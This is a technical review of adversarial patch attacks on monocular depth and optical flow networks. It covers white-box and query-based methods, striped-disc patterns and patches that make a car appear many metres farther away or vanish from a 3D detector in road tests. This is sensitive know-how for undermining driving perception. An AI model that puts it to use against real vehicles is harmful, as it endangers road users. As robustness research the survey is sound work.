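# Black-box adversarial patch attacks on depth and optical flow models

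## Depth and flow models, patches and query access

An adversarial patch is a small pattern, printed on paper or pasted into a digital image, that causes a computer vision model to make errors. Most research on these patches concerns models that identify objects, such as road sign classifiers and pedestrian detectors. Much less attention has gone to models that measure quantities such as depth or motion. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists 46 physical attack methods, of which one targeted depth estimation and one targeted optical flow.

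Depth estimation and optical flow are both pixel-wise regression tasks, which predict a continuous value or vector for every pixel of an image. Developers use them in automated driving, augmented reality and video editing. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe *BadPart* as the first patch attack to cover both tasks when the attacker knows nothing about how the model works internally and can only submit images and read the results.

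### What the models take in and put out

A monocular depth estimation (MDE) model takes one colour image and returns a depth map D, whose entry D(u, v) is the estimated distance from the camera to whatever is visible at pixel (u, v). Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, distinguish metric models, whose values are in real units such as metres, from relative models, whose values hold only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. When both scale and shift are unknown, αD + β is as valid as D for any positive α and any β.

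A single image does not determine depth. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of a blank wall, which may show a wall one metre away or five. A model has to infer depth from cues it learned on other images, and it sometimes gets the depth badly wrong even without an attack. Jiang and colleagues ran 18 evaluations of 11 recent metric depth models on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half of its measured pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even in the best of the 18 evaluations, the model failed on 7.7 percent of images. In 78.8 percent of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong. Anyone testing a patch therefore has to separate the error the patch causes from the error the model would have made anyway. Cheng and colleagues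 do this by running the model once with the optimised patch and once with a plain black patch in the same place, then comparing the two outputs.

An optical flow estimation (OFE) model takes two consecutive video frames and returns a two-dimensional vector for each pixel of the first, giving that pixel's horizontal and vertical displacement between the frames. *FlyingDrones* (Ruzicka, Pflugfelder and Cremers, 2026) writes this as F(x, y) = (u, v). A value of (12, 3) means that the same surface point is twelve columns further right and three rows further down in the second frame. When the camera moves, as it does on a car, nearly the whole image has non-zero flow, including parked cars and buildings. Networks such as PWC-Net first estimate the motion coarsely, then refine it at higher resolutions. RAFT, from 2020, instead compares all pairs of positions in the two frames and updates its estimate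 repeatedly. The three flow models that Cheng and colleagues attacked all predate RAFT.

The main kinds of vision model produce the following outputs for an image of 1242 × 375 pixels, the common size for driving images in this literature.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | one image | one label, or one score per class |
| Object detection | one image | a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score |
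| Semantic segmentation | one image | 465,750 class labels, one per pixel |
| Monocular depth | one image | 465,750 distances, one per pixel |
| Optical flow | two images | 465,750 vectors, or 931,500 numbers |

Segmentation is the task most similar to depth and flow estimation, since it also produces an output for every pixel. But it assigns each pixel a class from a fixed list, so an attack either changes the label or doesn't, whereas a depth estimate can shift by a little or a lot, from 20 metres to 21 or to 60. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attack on a classifier either succeeds or fails, while an attack on a regression model does some amount of damage, which can grow with further queries. This also makes published results harder to judge, because there is no natural threshold for success, and five metres of error matters more on the car ahead than on a distant hillside.

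### End-point error and the KITTI dataset

The usual measure for flow is end-point error (EPE), the length of the difference between two flow vectors. If the true motion at a pixel is (5, 0) and the model predicts (2, 4), the difference is (−3, 4) and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Papers report the average over some area, so four pixels with errors of 5, 3, 0 and 0 give an EPE of 2.

Unlike accuracy benchmarks, which compare a model's prediction with the true motion, Cheng and colleagues compare it with the model's own prediction for the black patch and average the difference over the patch area only. They paste the patch at the same position in both frames, so the correct flow inside it is zero and any motion the model predicts there is an error.

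Most of the images in these experiments come from KITTI, a public driving dataset. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it from a Volkswagen station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, on five days in September and October 2011 (*Vision meets Robotics*). The car carried four video cameras and a rotating laser scanner, which measured true distances. The corrected images average about half a megapixel; Cheng and colleagues give the size as 1242 × 375. The scanner measures only scattered points, which cover roughly 5 percent of the pixels in an image, according to Liu and colleagues. The depth benchmark contains more than 93,000 depth maps, according to KITTI's *Depth Completion Evaluation* page. The 2012 optical flow set has 194 training and 195 test scenes of static surroundings, according to KITTI's *Optical Flow Evaluation* page, and the 2015 set has 200 of each, with moving objects.

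KITTI's *Scene Flow Evaluation 2015* counts a flow vector as correct if its end-point error is below 3 pixels or below 5 percent of the true motion. The 5-pixel error in the example above fails both tests, but it would pass if the true motion were 120 pixels long, because it would then be 4.2 percent of that motion. In autumn 2026, the leading entry in the benchmark's table got 2.64 percent of flow pixels wrong by this rule, so a patch that shifts the flow by tens of pixels takes a model far outside its normal behaviour.

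End-point errors on KITTI are not directly comparable between inputs of different sizes, because one pixel is a larger share of a smaller image. Ruzicka and colleagues calculate that a pixel is about 0.21 percent of the width of a 480-pixel image and 0.05 percent of a 1920-pixel one. Geiger and colleagues also recorded KITTI only in daylight and around one city, so a patch that works across its scenes has worked in only a fairly narrow range of driving conditions.

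### Patches, noise and universality

The more familiar kind of adversarial attack adds noise to a whole image. Wei and colleagues write the altered input as x + δ, where the perturbation δ is usually too faint for a person to see. The attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. In a patch attack, the attacker may change only the pixels inside a small region, but can set them to any colour.

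That tradeoff matters when an attack has to reach the model through a camera. Faint noise tends to get lost in printing, in changing light and in the sensor, and Wei and colleagues note that physical attacks need strong perturbations because a sensor has to capture them. But a garishly coloured patch that may fool a depth model is also easy for people to notice, which Cheng and colleagues list among the limitations of their own patches.

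A patch that covers little of the image can still contain many adjustable values. The smallest patch in BadPart's main experiments, on seven publicly available models, measures 57 × 57 pixels. It covers about 1 percent of the 320 × 1024 input that six of the seven receive, but has 57 × 57 × 3 = 9,747 adjustable colour values. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier black-box patch attacks on classifiers mostly used images no larger than about 32 × 32 pixels. The 57 × 57 patch alone has more than three times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image.

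A patch can be universal or specific to a single image. The attacker optimises a single-image patch against one picture only. A universal patch is harder to make because it has to work on images that were not used to design it. Cheng and colleagues optimised each universal patch on 100 KITTI scenes, used 5 more to monitor progress, and measured the result on 100 new scenes. Once the search is finished, the attacker can apply the patch to new images without further queries. However, a patch that works across scenes does not necessarily work at every position in the image. In the main BadPart experiments the patch always sits at the centre, and the attack needs an additional averaging step to produce one that works elsewhere.

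### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can use them to calculate an exact gradient, which shows how to change each colour value in the patch to increase the error fastest. Optimising the patch is then much like training a network, except that the attacker updates the patch instead of the network's parameters.

An attacker without the model's parameters has two broad options. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds or obtains a substitute model, optimises the patch on it with exact gradients, and hopes that the target makes the same mistakes. This can work without any access to the target during the design, but it depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. In a query-based attack, the attacker submits images to the target itself and uses the outputs to design the patch. Researchers don't name these attacks consistently. Wei and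 colleagues describe the black-box attacker as someone who uses the target's predictions to train a substitute, whereas Cheng and colleagues treat substitute models and direct querying as separate categories. Cheng and colleagues chose querying because it avoids the work of training a substitute and assumes only that the attacker can see the model's output.

How much a query reveals depends on what the model returns. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the winning class. If a classifier returns "stop sign" for two slightly different patches, the attacker cannot tell which came closer to changing the result. In the soft-label setting, the model also returns a score for each class, so a fall in the "stop sign" score from 0.91 to 0.88 shows that the second patch is better. Detectors can expose scores too, and *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*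 (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses them to attack three detectors.

A depth or flow model returns a full map, so the attacker learns how much the output changed at each pixel. An image classification service can withhold its scores and still return a useful label, but a depth service has to return depth values because they are what it sells. It could round them or rescale every map to a fixed range, and either step would obscure the small differences that a query-based attacker looks for. But if its customers need accurate depth, it can't degrade the values much.

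### Who could have this access

Query access is easiest to assume when the attacker is a customer of an online depth service. Cheng and colleagues named two such services in 2024, a portrait-depth service from Google and an interface from the image-editing company Clipdrop, and tried their attack on Google's. Both accepted a user's own images and returned a value per pixel. One of them limited users to a single query per second, which still allows 86,400 images a day. Operators can tighten these 2024 conditions, but services that return a depth map for an uploaded picture are commercially ordinary.

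For vehicles, a harder case, the evidence Cheng and colleagues cite is Lambert's July 2021 report *Hacker shows what Tesla Full Self-Driving's vision depth perception neural net can see*, published on Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. According to the report, a hacker known as Green, who had root access (full administrative control) to the software in Tesla cars, extracted the depth network from his own car and published a video of its output as a three-dimensional cloud of points. The output had a lower resolution than in Tesla's own earlier presentation, and the network ran on only the main front-facing camera, one of the car's eight. InsideEVs covered the same video in *Watch What Neural Network-Powered Tesla Vision 'Sees' While Driving*.

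Cheng and colleagues take this as proof that attackers can read the depth map of a production car, and it does support that claim. However, a query-based attack also requires feeding the network thousands of chosen images and recording each output. Lambert describes a view of the network's output as the car drives but doesn't mention chosen inputs. Someone with Green's level of control might also be able to copy the network's parameters, which would allow a white-box attack that is faster than querying. The Tesla case therefore makes query access to a vehicle plausible for a skilled owner but doesn't demonstrate it, and the software involved is now five years old. Tesla still relies on cameras. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes its Cybercab as having eight cameras and neither lidar nor radar, so the car has no separate distance sensor that could contradict a false depth estimate.

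### Getting the patch into the picture

An attacker who can put a patch in front of a model's camera can't necessarily read the model's outputs. A user of an online service can do the equivalent of both, because they upload the image and control every pixel of it. Someone attacking another person's car may only be able to place the patch. They might design it using a car they own, then print it and leave it where the other car will pass. This requires no access to the victim's computer, but the victim's car must run a similar model, and the patch must still work when printed and seen through a camera.

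Wei and colleagues break a physical attack into steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and misleading the model. BadPart covers the computing. It inserts patches directly into the image file, so they aren't subject to the odd viewing angles, varying distances, uneven light and imperfect printing that Cheng and colleagues themselves name as obstacles. Optical flow adds another complication, because a digital patch stays at the same image position in both frames, whereas a roadside poster moves across the view as the car approaches, so its correct flow is no longer zero.

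In 2024, Cheng and colleagues called physical query-based patch attacks an unresolved problem. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues have since tested candidate patterns on a real scene during the search, though with projected light instead of a printed patch (*Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, 2025).

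## Why a small patch can disturb depth and flow: the white-box evidence

Several years before BadPart used queries to design patches, researchers designed them with full access to the depth and flow models. Their results indicate how much damage a patch can do when the attacker has exact gradients. For optical flow, this work also led to a tested explanation of why some networks fail badly and others hardly fail at all.

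### Patches that reverse the flow

The first patch attack on flow networks came from Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*. Training a patch takes many images, but KITTI had true flow for only 200 training scenes. They therefore used the network's own prediction on the unaltered frames as the reference, which let them train on about 32,000 unlabelled KITTI frames. For each pair of frames, they ran the network without the patch and with it, and compared the two flow vectors f and f̃ by the cosine of the angle between them:

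cos θ = (f · f̃) / (‖f‖ ‖f̃‖)

The optimisation changes the patch to minimise the average of this value. Suppose the network predicts (10, 0) without the patch. If it predicts (0, 10) with the patch, the cosine is 0, and if it predicts (−10, 0), the cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. A prediction of (−1, 0) also gives −1, because the cosine ignores length. The objective therefore favours flow in the wrong direction, regardless of the size of the error.

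During training, Ranjan and colleagues pasted circular patches at random positions, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and rescaled them by up to 5 percent, so that the result would not depend on one exact placement. As in BadPart, the patch was in the same place in both frames.

They made separate patches for five networks of two types. An encoder-decoder network compresses the two frames into coarse features and expands those features into a flow map. A spatial pyramid network, such as PWC-Net, starts with a coarse flow estimate and refines it. The table gives the average end-point error on KITTI 2015, with frames resized to 384 × 1280 pixels. Unlike BadPart's, these errors are distances from the true flow, averaged over the whole image.

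| Network | Type | No patch | 25 × 25 patch (0.1% of image) | 102 × 102 (2.1%) | 153 × 153 (4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | encoder-decoder | 14.56 | 29.07 | 82.41 | 95.32 |
| FlowNet2 | encoder-decoder | 11.90 | 17.04 | 38.57 | 59.58 |
| SpyNet | spatial pyramid | 20.26 | 20.59 | 21.22 | 21.00 |
| PWC-Net | spatial pyramid | 11.03 | 11.37 | 11.86 | 12.52 |
| Back2Future | spatial pyramid | 17.49 | 18.04 | 18.73 | 18.43 |

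A patch covering a thousandth of the image doubled FlowNetC's error, while the largest patch raised PWC-Net's by only 13 percent.

Ranjan and colleagues trained another patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and moved it between frames as if it were attached to something in the scene. It raised FlowNetC's average error from 14.56 to 86.12 pixels. Most of that error lay outside the patch, where the average was still 80.69 pixels. A patch covering about 0.5 percent of the image could disturb the flow in up to half of the image.

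FlowNetC was not used to train that patch, so this was a successful transfer attack. But FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC as a component, so the two networks are closely related. The same patch left PWC-Net's error almost unchanged, at 11.01 pixels, even though PWC-Net was one of the two networks it was meant to fool. The patch also had little effect on two classical flow methods, which use no neural network to estimate motion. LDOF's error went from 9.20 to 9.17 and EpicFlow's from 4.52 to 4.66.

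Ranjan and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed it in a real scene. It disrupted FlowNetC's output whether the camera was still or moving, and the effect vanished when a person covered the patch. Against FlowNet2, the patch worked better when the camera moved. They showed these results on video and gave no error figures.

The small numbers for the pyramid networks are averages over a whole image, which can hide a large local error. Ranjan and colleagues observed that the damage to PWC-Net stayed within the patch. The 102 × 102 patch raised the network's average error by 0.83 pixels. If all of that came from the 2.1 percent of the image under the patch, the error there rose by roughly 40 pixels (0.83 / 0.021). The estimate is rough because KITTI's labels don't cover every pixel, but it means that a network can look robust in this table and still be badly wrong in the area the patch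 covers.

### Matching a pattern that repeats

Ranjan and colleagues suspected that the encoder-decoder design made the networks vulnerable to patches. They gave each network the same noise image as both input frames, so that the true flow was zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the patch's influence spread across the whole image by the end of the encoder, and the decoder then amplified it. PWC-Net predicted large false motion at its coarse levels with or without the patch, but its finer levels largely corrected it.

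Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, reached a different conclusion after finding a mistake in the earlier experiment. Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the input colours for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from how they were scaled in training. With the correct scaling, FlowNet2, which had seemed fragile, was fairly robust. A 102 × 102 patch at the worst position in each image raised its error from 10.07 to 12.40 pixels, compared with 27.59 under the incorrect scaling. The patch still more than quadrupled FlowNetC's error, from 11.50 to 52.66, compared with 94.51 before the correction.

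FlowNetS is an encoder-decoder network that closely resembles FlowNetC but has no correlation layer. A patch of the same size raised its error only from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels, so the encoder-decoder design can't be the main cause of FlowNetC's vulnerability.

To match the two frames, a correlation layer compares the features at each position in the first frame with those at many positions in the second, and outputs a similarity score for each possible displacement. In ordinary scenes, one displacement usually scores clearly higher than the rest, but in a repeating pattern several score equally well. If a patch has stripes that repeat every four pixels, for example, shifting it sideways by 4, 8 or 12 pixels gives the same picture. Later layers spread this ambiguous signal into the surrounding area, where it overwhelms the correct matches.

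This is a version of the aperture problem, a long-known difficulty in motion estimation. Through a small enough opening, different movements of a repeating pattern look identical. In a network, the opening is the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence one feature. Before FlowNetC's correlation layer, the receptive field is 31 × 31 pixels, so many features near the middle of a 102-pixel patch depend only on the patch. The corresponding field is 106 × 106 pixels in RAFT and 631 × 631 in PWC-Net. Both are wider than the patch, so every feature also includes some of the surrounding scene, which helps the network find the right match. RAFT also pools the results of its all-pairs comparison, which further widens the area it uses and may explain why a 153-pixel patch did little more harm than the 102-pixel one.

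Schrodi and colleagues tested this account by swapping features inside FlowNetC. They ran the network once with a harmless noise patch and once with the adversarial patch in the same place, then replaced selected features from the second run with those from the first. The attacked network had an average error of 25.95 pixels. Replacing the output of the correlation layer cut this to 12.67. Replacing the features that bypass that layer instead did not help, and the error was 28.36. The attack therefore has to pass through the correlation layer to work.

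### A striped disc and a deeper encoder

If repetition is the cause, an attacker should be able to draw a harmful patch without optimisation. Schrodi and colleagues did so without gradients or queries, using a disc of fine black and white vertical stripes. At 102 × 102 pixels, placed at the worst position in each image, the disc raised FlowNetC's error to 46.12 pixels, close to the 52.66 of the optimised patch. At 153 × 153, the stripes gave an error of 52.27 and the optimised patch 51.99. The effect was stronger with higher contrast and thinner stripes.

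The 102-pixel striped disc did more damage to FlowNet2 than the optimised patch, with a worst-case error of 21.63 pixels compared with 12.40. So even an attacker with exact gradients doesn't necessarily find the most harmful pattern, and white-box scores are better read as a lower bound on a network's vulnerability.

Schrodi and colleagues used the same reasoning to repair FlowNetC. They added convolutional layers before the correlation layer and used smaller filters, which widened the receptive field from 31 to 103 pixels. The resulting network, Robust FlowNetC, had an error of 9.95 pixels without the patch, lower than the original's. The 102-pixel striped disc raised that error to 13.08 pixels at the worst position, an increase of about 3 pixels, compared with about 35 for the original network.

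They had also switched to RAFT's training procedure, which could account for part of the gain. However, they built several other variants with receptive fields between 19 and 103 pixels, and the worst-case error generally fell as the field widened. They then ran at least 20 new white-box optimisations against Robust FlowNetC for each patch size, and these did no serious damage either.

Schrodi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They gave RAFT the original FlowNetC encoder and removed RAFT's context encoder, a separate part that extracts features from the first frame to guide the refinement. Together, these changes raised RAFT's error from 8.69 to 19.12 pixels under a 102-pixel striped disc at the worst position. Either change alone raised it only to about 10. Since RAFT's later refinement steps stayed in place, this is good evidence that the parts before the matching stage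 matter for robustness.

A wide receptive field resolves repeated patterns, but it doesn't make a network robust to every attack. An optimised 102-pixel patch, at its worst position, raised RAFT's error from 5.86 to 8.48 pixels. Sensitivity was highest in parts of the image with large motion, such as fast-moving objects. Schrodi and colleagues also made RAFT, PWC-Net and Robust FlowNetC predict almost any flow they chose by adding faint noise to both whole frames. They computed the noise for each specific pair of frames, with full access to the network.

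### Pushing a car into the distance

A single-image depth network has no second frame to match against, so repeated patterns can't cause the matching failure they cause in optical flow. Schrodi and colleagues group single-image depth with recognition tasks such as classification, where the output depends directly on image features. An attack on depth has to change what those features indicate about distance.

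*Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) presents the earliest of the main patch attacks on depth. Its patch makes the network predict a fixed depth whatever the surroundings, according to *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024). Zhao and colleagues pasted the released patch onto a car in their own scenes and found an average depth error of 1.45 metres over the car. This figure probably understates what the method can do, because they had not retrained the patch for those scenes and Yamanaka's team had not designed it to shift the depth of a whole car.

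In 2022, Cheng, Liang and colleagues pointed out in *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* that the objective used by Yamanaka's team covered only the patch area, and they targeted the whole car instead. (Zhiyuan Cheng, the first author, later led the work on BadPart.) Their attack minimises the average of 1/D² over every pixel of the car, where D is the predicted depth. A pixel at 7 metres contributes 1/49, or about 0.020, while a pixel at 21 metres contributes 1/441, or about 0.002, so minimising the average makes the whole car appear farther from the camera. One further term shrinks the patch, and another keeps its appearance close to a natural style such as rust or dirt.

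The optimisation also chose where on the car to put the patch. Cheng and colleagues stopped shrinking it when it covered a ninth of the car's rear. They pasted the car into 100 KITTI scenes at a distance of 7 metres, roughly the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The average change in estimated depth over the car was 16.84 metres for the model Monodepth2, 15.23 for DepthHints and 6.31 for Manydepth. If the estimate increased at every pixel, Monodepth2 would place the car about 24 metres away.

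Most of the gain came from changing the objective. With the patch in one fixed position on the car, changing the target from the patch to the whole car raised Monodepth2's error from 8.47 to 14.95 metres. Optimising the position then added less than 2 metres. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. With a patch of similar relative size, the error over the car was 7.34 metres when the objective covered only the patch area, 17.72 metres when it covered only the rest of the car, and 19.18 metres when it covered both. The patch's shape, whether a rectangle, an irregular quadrilateral or a circle, made almost no difference.

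### Road tests and missed cars

Cheng and colleagues printed their patch, stuck it on the back of a BMW X1 and followed the car at 7 to 10 metres in a second vehicle with a phone camera. They drove three routes, each once without the patch and once with it. They calculated the true distance using the BMW's known height and its size in the image. Monodepth2's average error was 0.64 metres without the patch and 7.77 metres with it.

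They also converted each depth map into a cloud of three-dimensional points and passed it to PointPillars, a network that finds objects in such clouds. It detected the BMW in 1,171 of 1,291 frames (90.7 percent) without the patch and in 66 of 1,278 frames (5.2 percent) with it. The depth and detection models ran on recorded video, so no driving system reacted to the errors. PointPillars also relied only on the camera's depth estimate, so a car that identifies vehicles directly in the image or carries a lidar could still detect the BMW.

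A larger depth error doesn't necessarily make the detector more likely to miss the car. In the digital tests, PointPillars missed the car in 98 percent of scenes with Manydepth, which had an average depth error of 6.31 metres, and in 95 percent with Monodepth2, which had an average error of 16.84 metres. When the car's points lie at inconsistent distances, they no longer form the shape of a car, which may be enough to make the detector miss it.

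In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (CVPR 2024), Zheng, Lin and colleagues extended the attack to a car's whole surface, because a flat patch on the rear is of little use when the camera sees the car from the side. They optimised a pattern of 128 × 128 pixels and repeated it over the car, again minimising the squared inverse depth. For training, they rendered cars in the driving simulator CARLA from every direction at distances of 3 to 15 metres, with simulated rain, fog, shadow and glare.

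Zheng and colleagues compared their pattern with earlier methods, which they retrained on the same images and applied in the same way. The table gives the average depth error over the car, in metres.

| Texture on the car | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | Manydepth | Robustdepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 3.07 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Method of Yamanaka's team | 6.14 | 5.79 | 2.62 | 0.83 |
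| Method of Cheng and colleagues | 5.62 | 4.78 | 2.20 | 0.51 |
| Method of Zheng and colleagues | 12.75 | 10.31 | 6.78 | 2.24 |

The comparison favours the new method because the earlier ones were designed as flat patches and lose much of their effect when bent around a car. The row for random colours serves as a control. Random colours alone shifted Monodepth2's estimate by 3 metres, so not all of the change in the other rows comes from optimisation.

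For a physical test, Zheng and colleagues covered a 1:24 scale model of a Tesla Model Y with the printed texture and took 300 photographs. Monodepth2's average error was 10.21 metres outdoors and 10.67 metres indoors. These errors are hard to interpret because a toy car close to the camera looks like a real car much further away, and a network trained on real streets will estimate its distance as if it were full-sized. The researchers did not test whether a 3D detector would miss the car.

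Depth errors from different papers can't be ranked because the test conditions differ. The 2022 method causes a depth error of 16.84 metres in Monodepth2 in the original tests, 7.19 metres in Zhao and colleagues' tests, and 5.62 metres as a wrapped texture in the simulator. These tests differed in distance, viewing angle, scenes and how the pattern was applied.

### The cues behind a depth estimate

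He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, list the image cues that depth networks learn to rely on: object boundaries, shading, highlights, silhouettes and the place where an object meets the ground. They suggest this reliance explains why depth networks are fragile, but they did not test each cue separately.

The 2022 patch experiment allows a partial test. Cheng and colleagues compared the same car in the same scene with and without the patch. The car's outline, its size in the image and the point where its tyres met the road were identical in both versions. These are the cues with the firmest geometric link to distance, and all were still consistent with a car 7 metres away. Yet changing the surface on a ninth of the car's rear shifted Monodepth2's distance estimate by an average of nearly 17 metres. The network must therefore weight surface appearance heavily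 enough to override the geometric cues when the two conflict.

A car's estimated depth also depends on its surroundings. He and colleagues describe an earlier attack, AdvRM, that leaves the car untouched and puts a patch disguised as a road marking on the road, because depth models rely heavily on the road surface. For their own attack, they simulated small scratches on a camera's lens or cover, leaving both the car and the road unchanged. The scratches turn headlights and bright reflections into streaks across the image. On nuScenes, a driving dataset, the streaks made vehicles appear up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent further away. The attack shows that a streak near a car can shift its estimated depth even when an attacker can adjust only four numbers, the angle and position of each of two scratches. It isn't a white-box patch attack, though, since He and colleagues searched for the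 scratches without gradients.

### What a query attack can expect

How much damage an attacker can do to a flow network depends largely on the network's architecture. The striped disc causes large errors in FlowNetC without any queries, so a query-based attack has to do more damage than the disc to justify its queries. Against PWC-Net or RAFT, an attacker should expect mostly local damage. BadPart measures error only inside the patch area, so it can find large errors in a network that appears robust when error is averaged over the whole image. Such a result wouldn't contradict Schrodi and colleagues, but the disturbance would be much smaller than in FlowNetC, where the false motion spreads across the scene.

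The attack affected every depth model in these tests, but by very different amounts. The same texture moved Monodepth2's estimate by 12.75 metres and Robustdepth's by 2.24. Zheng and colleagues attribute Robustdepth's resistance to its training on simulated bad weather, so training appears to matter as well as architecture.

Patches transfer unevenly between depth models, which is the best argument for querying the target itself. In tests by Cheng and colleagues in 2022, a patch optimised on DepthHints caused an error of 9.04 metres in Monodepth2. A patch optimised on Monodepth2 caused an error of 12.84 metres in that model, but only 1.90 metres in DepthHints and 0.30 metres in Manydepth. An attacker who used Monodepth2 as the substitute would therefore have had little success against the other two. Querying the target avoids relying on a substitute, but the attacker then has to estimate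 the gradients. BadPart's evaluation includes a white-box attack for comparison.

Much of this evidence is old. The RAFT measurements date from 2021. The four depth models in the patch and texture tests appeared between 2019 and 2023, and all learned depth from driving footage without measured distances. Depth Anything, a more recent family of depth models, learned from a far larger and more varied set of images. That could make its models less dependent on the surface appearance of cars, but the results for Monodepth2 and similar models can't show whether it does.

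## Patch attacks on classifiers and object detectors, and what carries over

Without gradients, an attacker has to find a patch by trial and error. Researchers developed most methods for doing this on classifiers and object detectors. Some need only a number that shows whether a patch has improved, so an attacker can use them on depth and flow models with little change. Others rely on classes, which depth and flow models don't have.

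### A universal patch for classifiers

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made the first widely known universal patch, with full access to the models. At each training step, they pasted the patch into a random photograph at a random position, size and angle, then changed its colours to make a chosen class more likely. The optimisation looks for

p̂ = arg max E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

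where ŷ is the chosen class and A pastes the patch p into image x at location l, after a transformation t such as a rotation. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. Because of this averaging, the patch can't rely on one background or one position.

In their best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the optimised patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster was much less effective.

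They also trained a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. They never queried the fifth model during training, so this is a transfer attack, though they called it a black-box attack. The patch had some effect on an image recognition app for phones, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch works because a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several objects. The classifier learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent than any real one. They therefore expected a detector or segmentation model to label the patch as a toaster and handle the rest of the image normally.

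### From one label to many boxes

*DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) confirmed part of this prediction. The toaster patch did not stop Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, from finding the other objects in a scene. Faster R-CNN first proposes about 20,000 regions that might contain an object and then classifies them, so a patch has to affect far more than one decision.

They therefore optimised a new patch against the detector itself. During training, they labelled the patch as the only object in the image and adjusted the patch to reduce the detector's error on both the bounding box and the class. The standard patch was 40 × 40 pixels and sat in the top left corner.

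Mean average precision (mAP) is a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. A patch aimed at a chosen class cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.10 to 0.98. For a patch with no chosen class, the results table lists an mAP of 2.90, but the paper's text gives 0. A patch trained on YOLO, a detector that predicts all its boxes in a single pass, transferred to Faster R-CNN and lowered its mAP to 1.72.

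These scores overstate what a real patch could do. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) limited the DPatch method to colours that an image can contain, which the original had not done. The detector still scored 39.6, compared with 55.4 without a patch, and the patch was only slightly more harmful than a random image. Lee and Kolter's own patch, also limited to valid colours, reduced the score to as little as 7.2. According to *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), Lee and Kolter attacked YOLOv3 and optimised their patch to increase the detector's error on the real objects.

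A small patch can therefore disable detection elsewhere in the image if the attacker optimises it for that purpose. The 2022 depth attack by Cheng, Liang and colleagues similarly got most of its gain from targeting the whole car instead of the patch area. In both tasks, the objective has to cover the part of the output that the attacker wants to change.

### Random search

None of these attacks used queries to design the patch. The simplest query-based method is random search, which *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) applied to patches. The attacker repeatedly makes a random change, submits the image and keeps the change only if an objective L falls.

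To cause any wrong label, they minimised the margin between the correct class and its closest rival:

L = f_y − max f_r, taken over all classes r other than y

Here f_y is the score of the correct class y. If the scores are 0.70 for "stop sign" and 0.20 for the next class, L is 0.50. A change that moves them to 0.66 and 0.23 lowers L to 0.43, so the attacker keeps it. The classifier outputs the wrong label once L is negative.

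The method builds on Square Attack, which uses random search to add faint noise to a whole image. Square Attack starts with vertical stripes one pixel wide, then tries square changes at random positions (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021, *Back in Black*). Square changes have a particularly strong effect on convolutional networks, which most of the classifiers in these tests use.

A patch allows much larger changes than faint noise, so Croce and colleagues designed a version called Patch-RS. It starts with randomly placed squares whose colour channels are each set to their minimum or maximum. The squares it tries become smaller during the search, and near the end it changes one colour channel at a time. It also tries moving the patch to nearby positions.

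Patch-RS was tested on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, at 224 × 224 pixels. Each patch was made for a single image. The table gives success rates for two classifiers, VGG and ResNet. In the easier test, any wrong label counted as a success. The patch was 20 × 20 pixels (0.8 percent of the image), and the limit was 10,000 queries. In the harder test, the classifier had to output a randomly chosen class. The patch was 40 × 40 pixels (3.2 percent), and the limit was 50,000 queries.

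| Method | Any wrong label, VGG | Any wrong label, ResNet | Chosen label, VGG | Chosen label, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack (textures) | 46.1% | 49.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Gradient estimation | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Square Attack, adapted to patches | 85.6% | 78.5% | 70.9% | 53.7% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| White-box attack | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

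On ResNet, Patch-RS came within 3 percentage points of the white-box attack's success rate when any wrong label counted as success, but fell 39 points short when it had to produce a chosen label. On VGG, requiring a chosen label raised its median number of queries from 429 to 14,407.

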